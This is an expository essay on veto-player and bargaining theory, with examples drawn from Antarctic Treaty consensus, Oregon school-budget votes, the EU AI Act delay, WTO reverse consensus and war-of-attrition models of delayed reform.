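van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, studied the 1,595 working papers that went to the Antarctic Treaty's regular meetings from 1991 to 2025. They compared the 366 papers that they could classify as proposals to revise an existing arrangement or establish a new one, after checking the outcomes. The meetings adopted 220 of the 276 revisions (80 per cent) straight away, but only 38 per cent of the 90 new proposals. Adjusting for the period, the route through the agenda and whether a proposal concerned a particular site reduces the gap from 42 percentage points to 28, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 41.

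Many of the new proposals passed later. Of those that van Elteren and Kleshnina could trace, 83 per cent led to a formal instrument within two meetings, compared with 97 per cent of revisions. The gap was 10 percentage points after adjustment, and other ways of matching proposals to outcomes gave smaller gaps that could be due to chance. The meetings recorded an outright failure to agree on only 7 per cent of new proposals. They deferred or referred elsewhere another 30 per cent, and agreed to 24 per cent without adopting a formal instrument.

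The pattern could arise because revisions usually require less of members. If a member will accept small additional duties but not large ones, a modest revision can pass where a new arrangement cannot. It could also arise because treaty rules require regular reviews of many site management plans, which produce routine revisions. New proposals may also be broader or set precedents. And only arrangements that have passed can be revised, so revisions concern subjects on which agreement had already proved possible. Van Elteren and Kleshnina say their comparison cannot separate these explanations. They identified the patterns while looking at the records, so they present them as illustrations of their model and not as a test of it.

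China's position on emperor penguins shows that a country can accept a revision and oppose a new measure on the same subject. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the species, but the committee could not recommend it without the remaining member's support. In 2025 China co-proposed a revised management plan for a penguin colony at Amanda Bay, and the meeting adopted it. China continued to oppose special protection for the species as a whole, and the 2026 meeting did not resolve the question.

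Adoption does not mean that everyone wanted a proposal. Under consensus rules, a proposal passes if nobody blocks it, so members can stand aside without supporting it. Some may like the proposal but not enough to speak for it, while others dislike it but see no benefit in a fight. A strong opponent may stand aside because it needs the other members' cooperation later. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, such a member blocks a proposal only if

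G > βL

where *G* is its immediate gain from blocking, *L* is the future cooperation it would lose, and *β* is the weight it gives to the future. If *G* is 3, *L* is 10 and *β* is 0.5, the member lets the proposal pass, because it would lose 5 to gain 3. If *β* falls to 0.2, it blocks the same proposal, although it likes it no less than before.

Even good minutes may leave wide uncertainty about how often members stood aside. Suppose researchers examine 100 adopted proposals and find evidence that somebody stood aside on 10 and that every member actively supported another 30. There is no such evidence for the other 60, so the share on which somebody stood aside could be anything from 10 to 70 per cent. If the minutes mention neither support nor standing aside, the share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

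Sponsors also change proposals before adoption. In 2022 China and Russia objected to the expansion of two protected marine areas. The United States then kept the original areas and placed their upper boundary 20 metres below the surface, and the revised plan passed in 2024. But concessions do not always help. Supporters of a marine reserve off East Antarctica cut their proposal from seven areas to three between 2012 and 2015, but ten years later it was still a draft.

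### When more vetoes bring more reform

An extra veto cannot enlarge the winset, but it can change which policy within the winset the players choose. Suppose a rule requires 2 weeks of testing. If a player who wants 4 weeks decides alone, she raises the requirement to 4. If a second player, who wants 8 weeks, then gains both a veto and the right to make the proposal, he proposes just under 6, because the first player will accept anything between 2 and 6. The requirement rises by almost twice as much as it did with one player, although the range of acceptable policies is the same.

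Gehlbach and Malesky (2007) derived this result in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*. The result holds only if the veto players agree on the direction of change and the new player wants more change and controls the agenda. Gehlbach and Malesky looked for it in 24 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where most politicians at first agreed that the old socialist system had to end. They measured each country's progress towards a market economy on a scale from 0 to 100.

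Among countries that had barely begun to reform, those with more veto players tended to reform faster. A typical difference in the veto measure (one standard deviation) was associated with about 2 extra points of reform a year, compared with an average change of 3.8 points. The relationship turned negative once a country reached 43 to 51 on the reform scale, depending on the statistical model. For reforms that had met little resistance, the estimated turning point was higher, at about 72 for trade liberalisation and 83 for selling small businesses. It was about 40 for restructuring large enterprises and 44 for bank reform.

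*The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2010) argues that extra veto players weaken special interests that want an inefficient version of reform. For example, an industry might persuade a president to open markets in a way that protects its own profits, but find it harder to win over both a president and an independent parliament. Gehlbach and Malesky did not observe who controlled the agenda in each country. They inferred the importance of agenda control from a change in the direction of the effect, which another explanation can also produce.

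The special interests can include groups that gained from earlier reforms. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman found that the early winners in former communist countries often tried to stop reform halfway, because they profited from distortions in partly reformed markets and further steps would have ended their advantage. Such groups may be most dangerous when they need to influence only one decision maker, but one could also gain influence over a new veto player and use that veto to defend its profits. Whether another veto helps therefore depends on who can influence its holder.

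### Paying for agreement

Tsebelis's model excludes deals that compensate a reform's losers, but these deals are central to the political scientist Johannes Lindvall's account of reform. According to a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, his research project examined policies from trade to education and taxation. It concluded that governments in which several parties share power can often make large changes because they compensate the losers.

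Lindvall (2010), in *Power Sharing and Reform Capacity*, argues that the number of veto players matters less than whether the losers can trust the winners' promises. Suppose a union accepts weaker job protection this year in return for ten years of higher unemployment benefits. Once the labour law has changed, the government could cut the benefits. The party that represents the union's members has good reason to accept the deal if it expects to keep its veto over benefits, but much less if it may soon be out of government. A veto can therefore make reform easier when its holder can use it later to enforce the bargain. Lindvall adds that the same level of government must control all the policies in the package, since a national government cannot guarantee policies that only regional governments control.

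Compensation can also defeat the purpose of a reform. In the 1970s and 1980s, many European countries responded to rising unemployment by encouraging older workers to retire early. According to SNS's *Six obstacles for political reforms* (2021), this proved so expensive that it led to new demands for reform in the 1990s and 2000s. The brief also notes that some conflicts, such as those over immigration, leave little to trade because people see them in absolute terms. The chapter *How Reforms Fail* adds that compensation has political as well as economic costs, and that decision makers weigh both when deciding whether to pursue a reform.

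### What vetoes protect

A veto protects its holder from decisions that others would impose, though it can look like a defect in the studies above because they mostly set out to explain change. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that unanimity gives every member this protection but makes decisions harder to reach. Maggi and Morelli, cited by van Elteren and Kleshnina, showed that when no outside authority can enforce decisions, unanimity may be the only voting rule that members will respect. If a majority of Antarctic Treaty members could vote through a rule that Russia or China opposed, they would still have to make that country follow it.

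This protection extends only to those who hold a veto or can influence someone who does. It may therefore exclude a minority party in an oversized coalition but cover a powerful industry whose allies in the relevant ministry give it a veto in practice.

Vetoes can also make promises more believable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* explains that even policymakers who want only to maximise social welfare may be tempted to break a promise later. A government might promise low taxes to attract a factory, then raise them once the owner can no longer move it. Suppose an investor sees a 40 per cent chance that the next government will want to raise taxes in this way. If a second chamber must also consent, and would agree half the time, the risk falls to 20 per cent. Witold Henisz's research on veto points, investment and economic growth is part of the literature on this effect, and Gehlbach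 and Malesky used his measure of vetoes.

Ganghof notes that arguments about credible commitment depend on an unstated assumption about what the veto players want. A second chamber makes a promise not to tax a factory more credible only if that chamber might refuse to pass the tax. If both chambers want the tax, the second one gives the factory's investor no extra protection.

The value of a commitment also depends on how soon the government may need to change course. *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions* (Andersson and Lindvall 2018) argues from a mathematical model that governments typically manage crises better when one party holds power, but are more likely to invest in future welfare when several parties share power. An investment costs money now and pays off later, so a party has more reason to support one if it expects to have a say in how later governments use the returns.

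## How the fallback outcome shapes the bargain

When the status quo suits nobody, there is a wide range of changes that every veto player would accept. Who benefits depends on who makes the proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyze a local budget vote in which one party alone controls the proposal. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law sets the fallback, which might be last year's budget or no money at all.

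Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 100, and rejecting the proposal would result in a budget of 60. She will accept anything up to 140, which is as far above her ideal as 60 is below it. A setter who wants the largest possible budget will therefore propose 140.

| Budget if the voter refuses | Budget the setter obtains |
|---|---|
| 20 | 180 |
| 60 | 140 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 (she accepts no increase) |

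The worse the fallback is for the person who must consent, the more the proposer gets. If anyone could propose a rival budget, somebody would offer 100, and the outcome would be 100 in every row.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that the voter minds overspending as much as underspending, but the direction of the effect does not. A voter who prefers a budget of 130 to a fallback of 80 must want more than 80, so a fallback of 60 would be even worse for her, and she would prefer 130 to that too. When the fallback drops, the setter therefore keeps every vote he had and may gain others. The setter need not be greedy. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that more spending serves the community. A superintendent whose ideal budget was 130 would ask for 130 instead of 140, which would still be more than the voter wanted.

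Romer and Rosenthal also imagined a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. But in the model, voters approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a replacement even though every one of them would prefer a cheaper one.

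The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal doubt a reform that the US Congress was then considering, which would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to control spending, but few legislators would let funding for a programme such as national defence fall to zero, so an agency that controlled the proposal could use that prospect to ask for more money. Romer and Rosenthal argued that a fallback above zero would better restrain agencies that keep control of the agenda.

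### Evidence from Oregon's schools

Oregon's school districts offered an unusually good test. Each could raise money only up to a limit without its voters' approval. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. This limit, the fallback if voters rejected a larger budget, therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their needs half a century later, and in many it was zero.

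*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed 111 school districts that held budget votes in 1971. It estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it, though the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 per cent. The threat of closure was real, since some districts had closed their schools for several months after voters rejected a budget.

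The bargain depended on the fallback that voters believed they faced. Districts also received state aid, averaging $229 per student, but voters behaved as if it did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold, so the setters' strongest threat depended partly on the voters' mistake.

The simple model does less well at explaining what happened after a defeat, when one would expect officials to propose a smaller budget. Of the 42 districts where voters rejected the first proposal, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only ten of them cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. All 42 nevertheless passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a first defeat brings out voters who fear a closure, and that some opponents change their minds as it approaches. They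 cite a Michigan district where a proposal lost and then passed unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. A fallback may influence people more when it is imminent.

Oregon later changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Their finding is valuable because it follows a change in the rule, whereas the earlier study compared districts that may have differed in other ways.

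Not every official behaves like the setter in the model. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts and found that large districts acted more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, also found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to obtain more than voters wanted. Voters in small districts may find it easier to influence a proposal before it reaches the ballot.

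### What the proposer and the vetoer don't know

The setter can ask for 140 only if he knows that 140 is the voter's limit. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who does not know the limit and can offer a menu of options instead of a single proposal.

In one example, the fallback budget is 60, the proposer wants 160, and the vetoer's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between the two. The proposer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the shortfall from 160. His best single offer is about 127, but the vetoer rejects it if her ideal is below about 93, which happens a third of the time. Although he controls the whole agenda, he does better by letting her choose any budget from 60 to 160. She then picks her ideal and never uses the veto, so the average budget is 110 instead of 104, and he avoids the worst outcome, a budget of 60.

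Kartik and colleagues prove that, without side payments, the proposer can do no better than this full menu if the vetoer's ideal is at least as likely to be low as high. When the vetoer probably wants a large change, the proposer should offer less choice, and in some cases only the proposer's own ideal. This reverses the usual advice to give more discretion to people who share one's aims, because the proposer here offers choice only to avoid a veto. A bill that authorises spending "up to" some amount gives the executive a menu of this kind.

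When a vetoer is unsure what she wants, the proposer can gain by giving her partial information. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, show that a vetoer whose losses grow with the square of the distance from her ideal judges a proposal by how far it is from her expected ideal. Suppose the fallback budget is 100 and her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. She expects it to be 100 and rejects every increase. But the proposer could commission a study that reveals only whether her ideal is above 100. Half the time it is, and she then expects an ideal of 125 and accepts 150, the proposer's favourite budget.

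A vetoer who cannot evaluate a proposal has to ask why the proposer chose it. In an example from *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), each possible policy gives the proposer a benefit *x* and the vetoer 2 − *x*. The average *x* is 1, so a policy picked at random would benefit both on average. But a proposer who picks his own favourite from *k* policies gets, on average, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*k*. With three policies, that is 1.83, so a vetoer who can't check the proposal should still accept it, but with four it is 2.08, which exceeds the total benefit of 2, so she should refuse.

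Mutually beneficial proposals can still fail when the responder is sometimes able to evaluate them. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers a policy that benefits both parties in 84 per cent of cases, yet only 34 per cent of proposals pass. The status quo often survives even though the parties' interests mostly agree. Both would be better off if the proposer could commit to offering only mutually beneficial policies.

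### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo

A one-off budget vote settles spending for only one year, but most laws stay in force until somebody changes them. A party that agrees to a change therefore also agrees to a new fallback for the next negotiation.

In a simple example, two parties must both agree to any change in public spending, which is now low. The economy is in recession, so higher spending would benefit both parties this year, and the more frugal one would gain 3. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the economy will be normal next year. The frugal party would then lose 5 from the high spending, and the other party would refuse to reduce it. The expected loss of 4 exceeds the gain of 3, so the frugal party blocks the increase even though both parties would benefit from it now. It would agree if the increase expired after a year.

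Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, built a general model of this problem, in which two players choose repeatedly between two policies while their preferences fluctuate. The status quo matters only when the players disagree, because otherwise they adopt the policy they both want. Each player therefore favours the policy she would want during a disagreement, and supports the other only if her immediate gain is large enough. This bias makes disagreement more likely and the status quo therefore more important, which strengthens the bias further.

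Very patient players can end up in complete gridlock. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, the players never agree to change anything, even though they want the same policy 64 per cent of the time. In the version they published in 2016, Dziuda and Loeper conclude that this can happen to players whose preferences are almost identical. Impatience would help the players, because they would care more about immediate gains.

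Requiring more consents therefore does damage beyond shrinking the winset. In the many-voter version of the model, a higher supermajority makes voters more guarded, because each expects a bad decision to be harder to undo. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) finds that this polarising effect grows with the volatility of the policy environment. The parties thus have most reason to fear being stuck with a new rule when the subject is changing fast, which is also when rules most need revision.

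One remedy is a *sunset clause*, which makes a measure expire on a set date. Dziuda and Loeper find that, under fairly mild conditions, the players do better on average if the fallback returns to a fixed policy each period, because they can then vote on the present question alone. In some cases, each player would even rather give up its veto and let the other decide everything than keep a rule that requires both to agree.

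But an expiring measure can hurt the weaker party. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, modelled two parties that divide a budget each year between a public good, such as health care for the elderly, and benefits for their own supporters. One party, chosen at random, makes a proposal, and the other can only accept or refuse it. If spending on the public good lapses without a new agreement, the responding party has no bargaining power, because refusing would leave it with nothing. The proposer then spends only as much on the public good as suits its own side. If one party would choose to spend 30 per cent of the budget on the public good and the other 20 per cent, spending moves between those two levels as power changes hands, although the efficient level in this model is their sum, 50 per cent.

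If last year's spending continues by default, the party out of power can refuse a cut, so the fallback protects it from the party that controls the agenda, much as Oregon's safety net protected voters. Bowen and colleagues find that spending comes closer to the efficient level under this rule when the parties value the public good to similar degrees. Both parties can gain, even the one that cares less about the public good, provided they are patient and power changes hands often. Each has less freedom in office but is protected when it loses power.

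The two models lead to opposite recommendations because they assume different problems. Dziuda and Loeper let preferences change but leave out the proposer's advantage. In the spending model, the parties' values stay fixed and the main danger is the proposer's power. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, by Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, also considers changing circumstances and finds that a rigid default becomes inefficient. Sunset clauses can restore efficiency in simpler environments, while more complex ones may need rules that adjust spending automatically, for example by raising it in a recession.

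### Drift

A policy's effects can also change without a vote because the world around it changes, which is called *drift*. A minimum wage fixed in dollars loses about a third of its buying power in fifteen years if prices rise by 3 per cent a year. Employers who dislike the minimum wage can therefore weaken it by preventing an increase, without having to repeal it.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) that opponents of a larger American welfare state could reduce the protection it gave by blocking updates, which was easier and much less visible than cutting benefits. He pointed out that people's risks had changed as jobs became less secure and employers offered less generous health insurance. Scholars had seen the welfare state as stable because most of the major programmes had survived attempts to cut them.

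The spatial model can accommodate drift if players care about a policy's results instead of its text. Suppose two veto players want compulsory safety tests to catch 50 and 80 per cent of serious faults in AI models, and the present tests catch 60 per cent. New models then fail in unfamiliar ways, so the same tests catch only 52 per cent. The player at 80 wants better tests, but the player at 50 prefers the new result to the old one and blocks any update. If the tests catch only 40 per cent, both players want better ones, but the player at 50 will accept nothing above 60. Moderate drift therefore lasts as long as the players' aims stay the same. Severe drift leads to a correction, though it may only restore the original detection rate.

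*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel, 2014) uses drift to explain why legislators hand decisions to agencies. A legislature that needs a supermajority cannot keep adjusting a law, but it can authorise an agency to do so. Legislators may accept an agency whose aims differ somewhat from theirs, because the alternative is a law whose effects nobody controls. Delegation works only if the agency can make adjustments without going back to the same veto players each time.

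### The European Union's race to postpone its own law

The EU's AI Act is an example of a fallback that is a scheduled change. The Act, which became law in 2024, places duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and policing. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, were due a year later. By 2025 the technical standards companies needed as a guide to compliance were running late, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

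Only the Commission could formally propose a postponement, but the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, both had to adopt the same text, and it had to take effect before 2 August. Parliament needed a majority of votes, and the Council needed a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, so the status quo suited those who wanted a delay. But without an agreement the duties would apply on schedule, so the fallback suited those who wanted them on time. This made the supporters of postponement the challengers, who would have lost if either institution had failed to agree.

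According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending act took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the two sets of duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed these as the latest dates, with the duties starting earlier if standards and guidance were ready.

The setter model suggests why a long postponement could pass. A legislator who thought companies needed eight more months would have preferred any delay of less than sixteen months to none. The main set of duties was postponed by exactly sixteen months. Nobody knows what delay each legislator considered ideal, so the match proves nothing, but the example shows how an unattractive fallback can lead legislators to support a longer delay than they would choose.

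The deadline also gave leverage to anyone who could accept the original date, since they could ask for something in return for agreeing to postpone it. The final act contains new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which were not in the Commission's proposal. Many supporters of postponement probably wanted these bans too, so the deadline may not have secured them. A party that wanted only to keep the original date could have succeeded by prolonging the talks until August.

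The late decision hurt companies whichever way it went. Until the summer they could not be sure whether to prepare for August 2026 or for the end of 2027, and those that prepared early could not get their money back. The new dates are now the fallback for any future negotiation. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare, and if few are ready in late 2027, legislators will again find the fallback unattractive.

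### Rules that treat silence as consent

The EU's legislators had to act to stop a change. International organisations sometimes adopt the same arrangement deliberately, so that one reluctant member cannot hold up the rest. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's report on a trade dispute became binding only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block the ruling against itself.

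The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced this system, uses *reverse consensus*, meaning that members adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to join in rejecting its own victory. The rule gave no member new power to enforce rulings, but it removed the loser's veto because a failure to agree now leads to adoption instead of blocking it.

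Reverse consensus did not cover appointments to the Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals against panel reports. Those appointments still required ordinary consensus. The United States, which complained that the body was exceeding its authority, blocked new appointments from 2017. By December 2019 only one of the seven members remained, and the body needs three to hear a case. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can block a report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesia's restrictions on nickel exports.

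The losing country thus recovered its veto by refusing to fill a vacancy, without any change to the rule that had removed the veto. This worked because a seat stays empty unless someone is appointed. Assessing whether a default is secure therefore requires checking every body and appointment it depends on. A group of WTO members, including the EU and China, set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only the countries that joined.

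Shipping law uses a similar default to deal with indifference. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, amendments needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but too few then formally accepted them for any to come into force this way. The 1974 convention introduced *tacit acceptance* for most technical amendments. Once a two-thirds majority at the responsible committee adopts an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

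With 150 parties, the older rule would require 100 acceptances. If 60 governments accepted an amendment, 10 objected and 80 never replied, it would fail. Under tacit acceptance, the same amendment would pass unless the 10 objectors had very large fleets. A government that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, but it loses its power to stop the others. Some export licensing rules likewise treat an agency's late reply as consent.

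Tacit acceptance begins only after the members have adopted an amendment, which means determined opponents have to act before then. In October 2025, governments met to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have gone through tacit acceptance under a separate convention on pollution. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the meeting for a year passed by 57 votes to 49. Adjournment was enough for the opponents because the old rules remained in force while nobody voted on the charge.

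## Waiting for the other side to give in

In the French deadlock of 1922–24, every party wanted to end the deficit, but each hoped another party's voters would pay for it. The theory of such wars of attrition predicts how long the sides will hold out and how much they will lose in the meantime.

### Two equally matched sides

Suppose two departments share a failing computer system. Both want to replace it, but one of them has to pay the full $10 million. A department wins if the other one pays, which is worth $10 million more than conceding (*v* = 10). Until one agrees to pay, breakdowns cost each department $1 million a month (*c* = 1).

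Neither department can plan to give in on a date the other can predict. If department B knew that A would pay on 1 June, B would hold out until then, and A would do better to pay at once and avoid the breakdowns. When the two sides behave alike, each must therefore give in at a random time. Each side then has a constant concession rate, λ.

To find λ, consider whether A should hold out a little longer. Waiting costs A *c* per month, and B's possible concession is worth λ × *v* per month to A. If λ*v* were larger than *c*, A would always wait, and if it were smaller, A would give in immediately. A is willing to leave the moment to chance only if the two are equal:

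λ × v = c, so λ = c/v

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, each side's concession rate is 10 per cent a month. The contest ends as soon as either side gives in, which happens at a combined rate of 20 per cent a month, so it lasts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 months on average. By then each department has lost $5 million to breakdowns, and their combined loss of $10 million equals the whole value of the prize.

On average, neither department gains anything by fighting. Each has an even chance of saving $10 million, which is worth $5 million, and spends an average of $5 million for that chance. Splitting the bill or tossing a coin on the first day would have avoided the entire cost of the breakdowns.

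Half of these contests end within three and a half months, but about 9 per cent last more than a year. Because the concession rate is constant, two departments that have already waited a year can still expect to wait another five months. Neither can recover the $12 million it lost during that year, so the loss gives it no reason to stop or to continue.

If breakdowns cost each side $2 million a month instead of $1 million, the average contest lasts two and a half months and the total loss is still $10 million. If breakdowns cost each side $1 million a month but the new system costs $20 million, the average contest lasts ten months and the total loss doubles. Raising the cost of delay for both sides therefore shortens the contest without adding to the total loss, while raising the cost of giving in lengthens the contest and increases the loss.

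Random concession is only one possible equilibrium. If A is sure that B will never pay, A should pay at once, and B is then right to hold out. A department with a reputation for stubbornness may therefore get the other to pay immediately.

When concession is random and costs differ, the side that loses more by waiting is, oddly, more likely to win. Each side's concession rate has to keep the other side willing to wait, so it depends on the other side's cost. If B loses $2 million a month and A loses $1 million, A must concede at 20 per cent a month and B at 10 per cent. B then wins two contests out of three. This result requires each side to know exactly what the other is losing, which is rarely true in politics.

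### When each side hides its costs

In Alesina and Drazen's model of delayed budget reform, there are two groups, such as workers and business owners, and each knows how much waiting harms it but not how much it harms the other. The government's revenue has fallen. It covers part of its spending by printing money, which causes inflation, and borrows the rest. A settlement replaces the printing and borrowing with ordinary taxes high enough to stop the debt from growing. The group that gives in pays more than half of these taxes.

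A group gives in when the cost of waiting one more instant equals the other group's concession rate times the gain from being the one that did not concede:

rate × (2α − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − α)

This has the same form as λ*v* = *c*. Both sides of the equation are multiples of the yearly tax bill that a settlement would require, and the symbols have the following meanings:

- *rate* is the other group's concession rate, given that it has not conceded so far.
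- α is the share of the new taxes that the group giving in will pay. The other group pays 1 − α, so winning saves 2α − 1 of the tax bill every year.
- *r* is the interest rate. Dividing by it converts a saving that recurs every year into its value today.
- γ is the share of its spending that the government covers by printing money before the settlement.
- θ is the harm that inflation does to the group for each unit of money the government raises this way.

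A group that waits suffers harm of γθ and pays half of the inflation tax, or γ/2. If it gave in, it would pay a share α of γ in ordinary taxes, so the model subtracts γα from the cost of waiting. The borrowed part of the spending drops out because the group that gives in will owe its share of the debt later, with interest. A group that lost nothing by waiting would never give in, so the model requires θ to be larger than α − ½.

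Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, the government covers half its spending by printing money, and each group thinks the other's θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1. If the loser pays 60 per cent of the taxes and the winner 40 per cent, winning is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, or two years' tax bills.

| Harm from inflation (θ) | Gives in when the other's concession rate falls to (60–40 split) | Holds out for (60–40 split) | Holds out for (70–30 split) |
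|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25% a year | 0 years | 0 years |
| 0.9 | 20% a year | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.7 | 15% a year | 3.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 9.4 years | 23 years |

If the two groups have θ of 0.9 and 0.5, inflation continues for 1.3 years, and then the group with 0.9 accepts 60 per cent of the taxes. Under a 70–30 split, the same groups would take 2.9 years to settle. A more unequal split prolongs the contest because each group has more to gain if the other gives in.

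The group that inflation hurts more gives in first, and it then also pays the larger share of the taxes. Alesina and Drazen note that this group may well be the poor, who have fewer ways to protect their savings from inflation.

Delay in this model requires both an unequal burden and uncertainty about the other side's costs. If α = ½, winners and losers would pay the same, so the left-hand side of the equation is zero. Waiting still harms both groups, so they settle at once.

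If the burden is unequal but each group knows the other's costs, the group with the higher costs can see that it will lose, so it may as well give in on the first day and avoid the inflation. This assumes that both groups expect the higher-cost group to lose. The example of the two departments shows that other expectations can also be self-sustaining, so public knowledge of the costs makes a quick settlement likely but not certain.

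The most questionable assumption is that the groups cannot bargain over α, the split of the taxes. If they could agree to share the taxes equally, they would have no reason to hold out. But in France the choice was between indirect taxes and a levy on capital, neither of which divided the burden evenly. Parties may also doubt that a promise to share the burden will survive the next election. The model therefore fits disputes over a few unequal plans better than disputes over a sum that the parties can divide as they like.

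Institutions also affect how harmful it is to wait. Some countries link wages and savings to prices, which protects people from inflation and so removes much of the pressure to end it. Foreign aid may prolong the contest if it makes life easier for everyone, but end it sooner if it strengthens one side.

### Why a rejected plan passes later

In this model, each group learns about the other as time passes without a concession. At the start, each thinks the other may be suffering badly enough to give in at once. After a year without a concession, it can rule out the highest values of θ for the other group, which now looks tougher. The chance of a concession keeps falling until waiting is no longer worthwhile. The group may then accept the same plan it rejected a year earlier.

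Alesina and Drazen found several plans that seemed to fit this pattern. Raymond Poincaré stabilised French finances in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled his failed programme of 1924. Germany made several similar attempts before it ended its hyperinflation in November 1923. The Israeli government had earlier rejected many parts of the programme it adopted in July 1985.

Thomas Sargent argued that a stabilisation succeeds when the public believes the government is firmly committed to it. Rudiger Dornbusch objected that successful and unsuccessful programmes often looked much alike beforehand, so nobody could use credibility to predict which would work. In the war of attrition model, similar programmes can have different results because one is tried before the losing side has run out of patience and the other after.

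But other things besides the date had changed in each of these countries. The French right had consolidated its power by 1926. A new law allowed the German government to act by decree. The Israeli programme placed a heavier burden on labour than the failed attempts had. Alesina and Drazen treat a political victory as a form of concession, since the losers stop blocking the winner's plan. Under veto player theory, the explanation would be that the losers could no longer block the plan. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether the losers still had the power to refuse.

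Britain also had to repair its finances after the First World War, but did so quickly. The Conservatives were dominant and passed measures that suited their own voters. Other groups had little reason to hold out because they had little chance of winning.

### More than two sides

With more parties, the length of the contest depends on how many of them have to give in. Suppose six departments share the computer system, each loses $1 million a month, and one of them has to pay the $10 million for a new one. Each is willing to wait if the other five concede at a combined rate of 10 per cent a month, or 2 per cent each. The rate for all six is then 12 per cent a month, so the average wait rises from five months to more than eight. Over that time, the breakdowns cost the departments a total of $50 million on average.

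*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2026) studies contests in which only one player needs to give in and provide the result, but the players differ in how much they value it, what they would lose by providing it, and how patient they are. At most one player may give in at the start. If no one does, at least two players, possibly including that one, begin a contest in which any of them may give in at any moment. The others stay out at first, however much they value the result, because they expect someone else to give in soon. They join one by one as that becomes less likely.

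Other things equal, a player volunteers sooner if it has lower costs or less patience. Its timing also depends on what the others believe about it. If other departments think that one department probably needs the system badly, they wait longer for that department to pay. It then expects to gain less by waiting, so it pays sooner, even if its actual need is no greater than theirs. Parties therefore have a reason to hide how much they want a change.

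Li also shows that adding players does not eliminate the delay. When the players have the same cost and patience, the share of the benefit they lose by waiting approaches, as the group grows, the cost of volunteering divided by the highest value any player could place on the result. If volunteering costs 1 and the highest possible value is 4, a very large group loses about a quarter of the benefit. In a larger group, each player is less likely to act, which offsets the greater number of potential volunteers.

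Often one concession is not enough. A government may, for example, have to win over several parties before it can pass a budget. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, analyse contests in which a certain number of players must drop out before the rest can win, and apply their results to how long it takes to form a winning coalition. The outcome depends on whether players who give in keep incurring losses while the contest continues.

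Suppose five firms compete in a market that has room for only one, and a firm that leaves stops losing money. Three firms leave at once, and the last two wait for each other to leave. The firm that values the market least needs all four others to leave, and it knows that if any of them left, it would leave next. It gains nothing by staying, so it leaves. The same reasoning applies to the next two firms. When only two remain, each has a real chance that one more exit will give it the market.

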